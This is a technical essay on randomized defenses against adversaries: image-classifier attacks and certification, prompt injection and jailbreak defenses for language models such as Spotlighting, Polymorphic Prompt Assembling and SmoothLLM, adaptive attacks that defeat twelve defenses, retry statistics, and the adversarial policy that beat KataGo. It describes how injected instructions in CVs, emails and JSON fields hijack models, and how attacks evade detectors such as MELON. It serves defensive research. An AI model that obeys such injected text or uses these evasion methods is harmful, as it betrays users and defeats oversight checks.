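The attacker doesn't have to try every pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for a picture that would fool the network on average over the defender's random draws. If f is the classifier and t is a transformation drawn from the distribution T, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

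∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], where t is drawn from T

At each step, the attacker draws a few transformations, averages their gradients and changes the picture in the direction of the average. Athalye and colleagues identified fitting a fixed set as the flaw in the 21-pattern attack. Drawing new transformations at every step prevents this.

Their attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 defended by random resizing and padding from 32.8 to 0.0 percent, without changing any pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. They made the network give a wrong label of their choice for every picture, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. An attack that worked on 90 percent of the random draws would pass that test only 35 percent of the time, so the successful attacks must have worked on nearly all draws.

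The attacker never learned which pattern the defender would draw. To see why this didn't matter, write the chance that an attack a succeeds as a sum over the possible keys k:

P(success) = Σ P(k) × [1 if a works under k, otherwise 0]

Unlike an exploit that needs one exact address, which works under only one key, a single altered picture can defeat random resizing under almost every key, because the same network with the same weaknesses processes every version. Evans and colleagues call this kind of attack entropy reduction, and heap spraying is another example. Adding more resizing patterns helps only if the network responds to them so differently that no single picture fools it on most of them.

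Randomizing the network worked no better than randomizing the picture. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random each time the network runs. Its developers had tested it against an attack that took one gradient step, calculated from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to 0 percent.

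Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the same 2018 conference, including these two. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to use, through randomness or other means, and the team broke six of them completely and one partly. They could not weaken the results for adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. A network trained this way remained 47 percent accurate on CIFAR-10.

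Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defense only obscures its gradients, such as single-step attacks outperforming iterative ones. Other researchers began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned that a defense can show none of these signs and still depend on obscured gradients, as defenses that add noise inside the network often do.

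### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add different random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy and return the most common label. Others had already shown that such a vote resists small changes to the picture, and Cohen and colleagues proved the size of the largest change it is guaranteed to withstand.

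The noise is Gaussian, meaning that the change to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and pB the share that get the runner-up. No alteration smaller than R can change the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

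R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

R limits the total size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values (the ℓ2 norm), which run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). If R is 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 163 brightness levels or 100 values by 16 levels each.

The proof for two labels asks how badly an alteration of size d could affect the vote. The altered picture has its own cloud of noisy copies, which largely overlaps the original cloud if d is small compared with σ. All the defender knows about the network is that it gives label A to at least a share pA of the original cloud. The worst possible network consistent with this has a straight boundary at right angles to the alteration. Even for that network, label A's share of the new cloud is

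Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

With the numbers above, an alteration of size 0.5 could at worst reduce A's share from 90 percent to 61 percent, and one of size 0.64 could reduce it to a tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no stronger guarantee is possible from the vote shares alone, because for any larger alteration, some network with the same shares would give a different result.

Unlike address randomization, this guarantee doesn't depend on a secret. An attacker who knows the network's weights, the noise level and the formula still can't change the majority with an alteration smaller than R.

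### Averaging without fresh randomness

If the protection comes from averaging, using the same noise for every picture should work about as well as drawing new noise each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). With about five or more noisy copies per vote, fixed and new noise protected the classifier equally well against an iterative attack.

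Fresh noise was worse than fixed noise against an attacker who submitted the same picture repeatedly, for the same reason that rotating between platforms eventually exposes a weak one. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of 100 right votes in a row is 37 percent. With fixed noise, the answer never changes, so repeating the query doesn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues concluded that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust classifier, but one of their three comparisons is less clear. DiffPure is meant to remove an attack by adding noise to a picture and then removing the noise with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent with two alternating patterns. Three alternating patterns matched fresh noise. Most of DiffPure's robustness therefore didn't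 depend on randomness, but varying the noise raised its measured accuracy, either by protecting the classifier or by making the test attack less effective.

Fixed noise also raises a problem for the proof, because the theorem concerns the vote over all possible noise, while a real system uses a sample. An attacker who knows the sample in advance could look for a picture on which the sample's vote differs from the full vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a vote over random values drawn in advance can perform almost as well as the original randomized classifier. The number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks to be covered.

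### What smoothing costs

The guarantee does not cover large alterations. The table gives results from Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the noise level that worked best for each size of alteration. A picture counts as protected only if the system labels it correctly and proves that no alteration up to that size can change the label.

| Size of alteration | Pictures protected | Accuracy with no attack |
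|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise protects against larger alterations but makes the pictures harder to recognize. The attack on random resizing also used much larger alterations than any of these. Changing every pixel value by 8 brightness levels in a 299-by-299 color picture gives a total of about 16 on this scale.

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee only for this measure of size. Rotating a picture by a few degrees, for example, changes many pixels by large amounts even though people hardly notice. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), some researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, and others have proved limits on what it can do.

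The system also has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. To certify a prediction, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Predicting a label without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to answer 12 percent of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system refuse often by altering a picture so that the vote is nearly tied.

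### Can a mixture beat every single classifier?

A defender can also pick one of several networks at random for each picture, without taking a vote. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that such a mixture can always do better than a single deterministic classifier. They modeled this as a game in which the attacker responds to the defender's choice and is penalized slightly for altering pictures. Training a classifier against the best attack makes a different attack the best one, so no single classifier is safe from every attack.

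One solution is to mix a classifier with a second one trained on attacks against the first. In a small example, the attacker could fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training reduced this to seven. Choosing between the original and the second classifier with equal odds left two attacks that always worked and nine that worked half the time, an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

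On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported 55 percent accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Their attack used the exact probability of each network to average over the two, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for randomized defenses.

But they had averaged the networks' errors, and Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this can make the attack fail. Suppose a picture is 0.8 units from the boundary where each of two networks changes its label, and the directions to the two boundaries are at right angles. An attacker who can move the picture 1 unit can push it straight across either boundary and succeed half the time. Following the average error may instead move the picture diagonally, only 0.71 units toward each boundary, and fool neither network.

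Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that targets the networks in a mixture one at a time and keeps a change to the image only if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 mixture, accuracy was 61.1 percent under the older attack and 40.7 percent under the new one, which is lower than the 45.7 percent that the more robust of its two networks scored alone. Mixtures built by the method of Pinot and colleagues did worse than a single network on all four image datasets tested. The best choice was to use the stronger network every time.

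This is strong evidence against the mixtures people had built, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes an exact best response that training only approximates. Dbouk and Shanbhag later proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) that a mixture is never less robust than its worst member, whereas a classifier that averages its members' outputs can be less robust than all of them.

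The disagreement partly depends on what the mixture is compared with. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) worked out when a mixture beats every network it draws from. They also showed that, for any randomized classifier on a problem with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well, though it may not be one of the networks in the mixture. They described where to find such a classifier for mixtures and for networks with added noise.

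Randomness can have an advantage when there are more than two labels. For example, suppose an attacker can make any two of three pictures, labeled A, B and C, look identical, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each of these shared versions one label, so it can protect only one of the three pictures. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels gets each picture right half the time, which raises average accuracy under attack from 33 percent to 50 percent.

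Gnecco Heredia, Sammut, Pinot and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, and concluded that randomization can be crucial when there are many labels. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) gives a more general condition. Randomness helps if several solutions are equally good, no single input defeats all of them, and the attacker can't control the random draw.

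For randomization to help, the attacker must also have few attempts. In the three-picture example, a second try with a new draw reduces the randomized classifier's accuracy from 50 to 25 percent, while the deterministic classifier's stays at 33 percent.

### Pools of models

Some researchers have used mixtures explicitly as a moving target defense. *MTDeep* treats the choice of network as a game in which the defender first sets the probability of using each network, and the attacker, knowing these probabilities, picks the best attack. The defender also has to keep the system accurate for ordinary users. The table gives the lowest accuracy of several pools of networks against six attacks, each made for one network, calculated from the measurements in *MTDeep*.

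| Networks | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet alone | 21% |
| VGG-19 alone | 22% |
| VGG-16 or VGG-19, equal odds | 24% |
| GoogLeNet or VGG-19, equal odds | 34% |

Mixing two networks helps noticeably if they are different, but hardly at all if they are similar. But none of the six attacks was designed to target a whole pool of networks.

Later designs change the pool as well. *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varies which networks take part and their smoothing settings for each request. Morphence generates a pool of models from one base model and regularly replaces that pool with a new one prepared in advance. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) lists reducing the transfer of attacks between models as one of the main challenges. A new pool makes the attacker's earlier work obsolete only if its models have different weaknesses from the old ones,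 which is hard to achieve when they all come from the same base model.

Measuring transfer can also make a pool look safer than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87 percent accurate on adversarial examples made for the other two. But when the defender chose among the three at random, an attack designed for the whole group reduced average accuracy to 14.9 percent, compared with 43.4 percent under the older attack. An alteration made for one network may fail on the others even though a different alteration of the same size fools several at once.

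Choosing among networks at random can still help against an attacker who has no copy of them and must learn from their outputs, because it makes those outputs less consistent. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, which disappears if the attacker can obtain the networks or build good substitutes.

### Certified defenses in 2026

Recent work on smoothing has concentrated on reducing the computation it needs. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the vote share from the original picture, then lowers the estimate by a margin calibrated on other pictures. One pass through this network replaces thousands of noisy evaluations and protects nearly the same share of pictures. The second network needs training data from ordinary smoothing, so the method saves computation only when many pictures use the same classifier and noise level. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*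 (2026) also proposes substitutes for the full certificate that need less computation, with guarantees that hold on average over inputs.

Smoothing works with any classifier because its proof assumes nothing about the underlying network. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models by randomizing prompts. A chapter in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers this adaptation.

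The main alternative to smoothing uses no randomness. It limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, so the size of the alteration the network can withstand can be calculated directly from its output. Cohen and colleagues considered such methods too loose for large networks in 2019, but *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to networks with more than a billion parameters. It criticizes smoothing for needing thousands of evaluations per picture and for leaving a small chance of a false certificate, usually below 0.1 percent. That chance matters most when an attacker can submit many pictures and needs only one false certificate. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error and doesn't require the defender to keep anything secret.

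## Language models with randomized prompts

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one text, called a prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the material and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. In a related attack, called a jailbreak, users themselves try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden.

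### Why a missing marker doesn't stop an instruction

Code injection also makes a system treat data as instructions, but an injected command that lacks the key decodes to nonsense under instruction-set randomization and fails to parse under SQLrand.

A language model has no comparable barrier. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions between two secret markers, but that request is also text, and the model follows it only some of the time. An injected instruction can still work without the secret. Programmers fixed SQL injection by passing data to the database separately from the command. David C therefore doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

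*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how loosely models interpret the markers that separate pieces of data. AI agents often receive data as JSON, a format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields. The attacker controls one field, such as the body of an email, and writes text there that looks like a second email from someone else. An ordinary program accepts only the exact characters as markers, so the attack fails. Against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of tests. Replacing the quotation marks in the fake record with dollar signs lowered the success rate against GPT-5.2 only from 42 to 39 percent.

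### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to show a model which text not to trust. The simplest puts the symbols << and >> around a document and tells the model never to obey anything between them. These markers are always the same, so an attacker can include >> in the document to make it appear to end early. Another version, datamarking, inserts a special character throughout the document.

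Microsoft (2025) uses Spotlighting as one layer of defense, along with tools that detect attacks. According to Cyber Security News, its delimiters are random. Random delimiters prevent an attacker from faking the end of the document unless the model has revealed the delimiter, for instance by repeating it in an answer. The model can still follow an instruction that stays inside the delimiters.

Part of Spotlighting's effect does not depend on secrecy. In tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google inserted a marker into emails every eight characters. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack, and Google expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

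Choi and colleagues tested a random secret by adding six random characters to the name of every data field and telling the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. If the suffix uses lowercase letters and digits, as in their example, it has 36^6 possible values, or about 31 bits of entropy. The attack success rate on JSON data fell to between 0 and 3 percent. On web page data, where the random characters replaced the numbers that identify buttons, it fell to 0 from between 33 and 100 percent.

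When the attacker was given the correct secret, attacks on web pages succeeded 60 to 100 percent of the time, so secrecy had been protecting those pages. On JSON data, the rate stayed at 3 percent or less, so something else must have protected those fields. Perhaps it was the added instruction, which may have made the models read field names more carefully.

The protection was weaker when GPT-5.2 worked as an agent on longer tasks. Random suffixes reduced the attack success rate from 49.1 to 28.7 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell only from 86.5 to 83.3 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list. For example, when asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a fake one even though its fields had the wrong suffix. A program that enforced the suffix would have discarded the fake transaction.

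*LTBD* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the model to recognize four special delimiters that the attacker is allowed to know. Forging them gave the attacker almost no advantage over an ordinary injection. However, training included the same five kinds of forgery as the test, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

The best-known defense built on random prompts is Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) reasoned that attackers need to guess how an application arranges its prompts. For each request, PPA picks a random pair of separators from a list and puts the user's text between them. It also adds an instruction that names the separators and tells the model to ignore any commands between them.

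The team used an evolutionary search to find good separators. They wrote 100 and tested them against variations of the 20 strongest attacks in their collection. They kept 20 separators that failed less than 20 percent of the time, had a language model write variations on these, and repeated the process with the best results. This produced 84 separators that failed at most 10 percent of the time, and at most 5 percent on average. Long separators with labels such as BEGIN worked best. No emoji separator had a failure rate below 10 percent.

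The secret is the choice among 84 separators, which has 6.4 bits of entropy. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct guess always defeats the defense and that a wrong guess still succeeds with some average probability q. If the attacker knows the whole list of n separators, each attempt succeeds with probability

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

With n = 84 and q = 5 percent, P is 6.1 percent. With a million separators it would only fall to 5 percent, because most successful attacks don't need the secret. Lowering q therefore helps far more than adding separators. The formula assumes one guess per message, but an attacker who knows the list might put many closing separators into one message, much as heap spraying covers many addresses at once.

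For the main test, the team collected or adapted 1,200 attack texts of 12 types and tried each one five times on an agent that summarizes text.

| Model | Attacks stopped | Most successful type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | Fake completion, 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 98.1% | Fake completion, 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7% | Role playing, 10.0% |
| Llama-3 | 91.8% | Role playing, 33.4% |

The reported defense rate above 98 percent holds for only two of the four models. In a fake completion, the attacker writes text that makes it look as if the model has already finished its task.

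None of these attacks adapted to PPA, and the team left adaptive attacks to future work. They also didn't compare random separators with always using the best one, so the test doesn't show how much the randomness contributed. The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. In an earlier test on GPT-3.5 with the same separators, attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time with the best of five wordings and 95 percent with the worst.

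### A longer secret for PPA

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) addresses leaked separators. Liu also worked on the original PPA, which picks from 84 separators. If the model reveals one, an attacker can keep using it in attacks until PPA picks it again. In one series of 100 requests, a single separator came up eight times. The new version creates a 96-bit separator for each request. The table compares attack success rates for the two versions.

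| Attack | Model | One of 84 separators | New separator each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and false urgency | Llama-3.3 | 88% | 38% |
| Disguised spelling and false urgency | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Instruction split into parts | Llama-3.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Several methods combined | Llama-3.3 | 40% | 20% |

No separator leaked in any run in the first two rows. An attack that succeeds 38 percent of the time against a 96-bit secret doesn't work by guessing the secret, so more entropy wouldn't stop it.

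Better secrecy also can't easily explain the drop from 88 to 38 percent, because the attack text was fixed and didn't use a stolen separator. The new separators are all long and labeled BEGIN and END, so they may have been clearer to the model than some of the old ones. Comparing them with a fixed separator of the same form would settle this. On DeepSeek, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

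The new version did limit the damage from leaks. An attack that inserted fake boundaries made the model reveal its separator in 47 percent of runs with the old version and in none with the new one. When an attack asked the model to repeat the boundary text, the model did so every time in both versions, but with the new version a separator revealed this way is useless for the next request.

### SmoothLLM

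SmoothLLM, an earlier defense against jailbreaks, randomizes the user's text itself. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that automatically generated jailbreaks often stop working if a few characters change. The defense makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and combines the results. They reported the best protection at the time against four methods of generating jailbreaks, with a small loss of performance on ordinary prompts. One of these methods, GCG, searches for a string of characters, often meaningless, that makes a model comply. SmoothLLM also resisted a version of GCG adapted to the defense.

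The secret is which characters change and what replaces them. If 10 characters change in a 100-character prompt, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose their positions. That gives each copy about 44 bits of randomness, before counting the replacements. A model that quotes its prompt would reveal the changes, but the next prompt gets new ones.

An attacker doesn't need to know the changes if the request works despite them, and a plainly worded request can survive many typing errors. Suppose nine copies vote, and each independently lets the attack through with the same probability. The majority vote lowers the attacker's chance from 30 percent to 10 percent, but raises it from 70 percent to 90 percent. Voting on noisy images comes with a guarantee against small alterations, but someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request.

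### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tested 12 defenses for language models with attacks adapted to them. They used four methods and chose those they thought most likely to work on each defense:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
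- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people tried to beat the defenses by hand.

Seven of the defenses worked with any model. For each one, the table shows how often a fixed prompt injection succeeded, then how often the search attack did.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
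|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The other five defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, up from 2 percent in its developers' test. They succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against RPO, an optimized safety prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which also rely on training. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time. People in the competition beat every challenge, including the 31 percent of shared scenarios where the search attack failed.

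Nasr and colleagues did not test PPA or SmoothLLM. Two of the 12 defenses they tested relied on a secret, but none, as they describe them, randomly rearranged or altered the main prompt. Their results therefore don't show how PPA or SmoothLLM would do against adaptive attacks.

Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if that model fails. Successful attacks let the second model repeat the key but still changed the main model's task. The attack text didn't need to contain the key. In training, however, the attacker received a score based partly on how likely the second model was to repeat the key, which is more feedback than an outsider would normally get.

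MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions, the untrusted text must be causing them. On Llama-3.3, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about how MELON worked. When the search used full knowledge of MELON, it found attacks that stayed inactive whenever the task was to write a summary, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

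The attacks that Nasr and colleagues published against Spotlighting presented the malicious action as a step the model had to take before it could finish the user's task. Because these attacks didn't imitate a delimiter, they wouldn't have had to guess a random one, although only a test could show how often they would succeed against random delimiters. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, but Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to overcome that.

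*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) later tested nine configurations against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, the attacker tried to extract secrets that the model had been given. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can only block what a program can recognize, such as a known password.

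### How random answers help an attacker who can retry

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as with repeated guesses at a changing key. At 2 percent per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 87 percent.

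As with image classifiers that add noise, retrying helps an attacker only if something changes between tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that this change can come from the attacker's prompt, or from randomness in the model or its defense. PPA uses a different separator on each try, and SmoothLLM uses different typing errors, so the same message may succeed on a later try. On Llama-3, role-playing attacks got past PPA 33.4 percent of the time. If each attack had that chance on every try, at least one of five tries would succeed 87 percent of the time.

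*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100 percent when the test looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when another model judged the answers, and about 42 percent in an informal review by people. Many of the apparent successes were probably useless answers, but even at 42 percent, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

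We can't use an average success rate in the formula, because some requests succeed much more often than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as unknown and different for each prompt. If half the requests succeed 4 percent of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 2 percent, but 100 tries produce at least one success for only 49 percent of requests.

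*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the curve that earlier researchers measured when they averaged over many harmful requests. If A(k) is the share of requests that succeed within k tries, then

−log A(k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the attack. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average falls more slowly because after many tries, mostly the hard requests are left. The table compares three cases that all start at 2 percent. The value b = 0.5 is only an illustration.

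| Tries | Every request at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0% | Power law with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 68% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 88% |

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success speeds up after very many tries, but the paper attributes this speedup to the limited number of requests in their tests. A developer who has measured 100 tries should therefore be cautious about predicting the result of 10,000.

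### Rate limits and detection

A rate limit slows an attacker down by restricting the number of tries. If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker allowed five tries a day has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on the first day and a 95 percent chance within a month. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit. The limit would also have to be very strict against adaptive attacks, since the search attack of Nasr and colleagues typically needed only 14 queries when it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting.

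An attacker using prompt injection can also spread the attempts over many victims. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant that follows the email's instructions 2 percent of the time, can expect about 20 successes without sending anyone a second message.

Detection helps more because it can end the attack. Suppose each failed try has a probability d of being noticed, after which the defender blocks the attacker for good. The attacker succeeds before that happens with probability

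p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the defender notices a failed try is 67 percent when the defender notices 1 percent of failures, 17 percent when the defender notices 10 percent, and 4 percent when the defender notices half. These odds apply only if the attacker can't return under another name.

David C recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs and actions and responding to failed actions, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks. But attackers can do much of this refining offline, on their own copy of a system. PPA's code and its 84 separators are public, and anyone can download Llama-3. Attackers can't use an offline copy to learn a 96-bit separator that is created for each request, so such a separator protects against attacks that depend on knowing it.

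## A fixed Go program, and random choice compared with adaptation

In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. Suppose an attacker wins a dollar if the choices match, and a defender wins a dollar if they differ. If the defender plays heads with probability p, an attacker who knows p can win with probability max(p, 1 − p) by always playing the likelier side. The defender's best choice is p = 1/2, because the attacker then wins half the rounds on average, whichever side they play. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defender except how the next coin will land.

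Both players then break even on average. This is the value of the game, the best average result that each player can guarantee. A defender who flips a fair coin never averages more than this, even against a poor opponent. If the attacker plays heads 70 percent of the time, a defender who notices can always play tails and gain an average of 40 cents a round. But looking for patterns is risky, because the attacker can play heads until the defender expects it and then switch to tails.

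### When random choice protects the defender

The coin protects the defender only if no single attack beats every option the coin could select and the attacker must act before seeing the result. An attacker who could see the result first would win every round, just as a leaked address defeats ASLR.

A second game shows why the attacks matter as much as the secrecy. The defender runs version A or version B of a program, and the attacker has three attacks:

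| Attack | Success against A | Success against B | Success if a fair coin picks the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Made for B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Works on both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the attacker had only the first two attacks, the coin would halve their chance of success. The third is a circumvention attack, so the coin is useless against it, whatever odds the defender chooses.

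Equal odds can be a mistake even when both conditions hold. Suppose a defender can monitor only one of two servers, and an unnoticed break-in costs $3 million at the first and $1 million at the second. With equal odds, the attacker chooses the first server and causes an average loss of $1.5 million. Always monitoring the first server is better, because the attacker can then cause at most a $1 million loss, at the second. The best policy is to monitor the first server three quarters of the time, which limits the average loss to $750,000 whichever server the attacker chooses.

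*Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (2018) applies this kind of reasoning to placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network, and treats equal odds as a naive baseline. It says the defender should always use the same placement if one is clearly best for both security and performance, but that this is unlikely in practice. The defender needs to know what is at stake to find the right odds, but after finding them does not need to react to anything the attacker does.

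### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human, is a static AI system during a match. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game could continue. Go players measure search in visits, and KataGo surpasses the best humans with about 128 visits per move.

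Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The team could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

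The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

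This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary isn't a strong Go player, and human amateurs can beat it.

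People can use the same strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy to beat KataGo and four other leading programs.

### Why KataGo's own randomness didn't help

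KataGo already made random choices. It can pick its final move at random, favoring the moves it has searched most. It can also evaluate the current position in a random selection of the board's eight rotations and reflections and average the network's results. These features make its play more varied and its evaluations more stable, but nobody designed them to stop an attacker.

The weakness persisted because rotating the board leaves the ring intact, and the network misevaluates it from every angle, so averaging several views doesn't correct the mistake. Choosing the final move at random doesn't help much either if the search has favored moves that lose the ring. The attacker never saw KataGo's random draws in advance, so the secrecy condition held, but the other condition failed because one strategy beat nearly every draw.

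The adversary could ignore some of this randomness. Its standard search left out the rotations and reflections to save computation. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that included them, and it did no better.

Choosing at random between Go programs such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would probably not stop someone who understood the ring strategy, because people have used it to beat both. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These low rates show that it had learned to beat KataGo in particular, but they are weak evidence that the other programs are safe.

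### Nine rounds of retraining

KataGo might learn to recognize the ring strategy even if randomness failed against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of making a Go program more robust and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defense in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that contained rings. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For the second defense, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained a new program from scratch.

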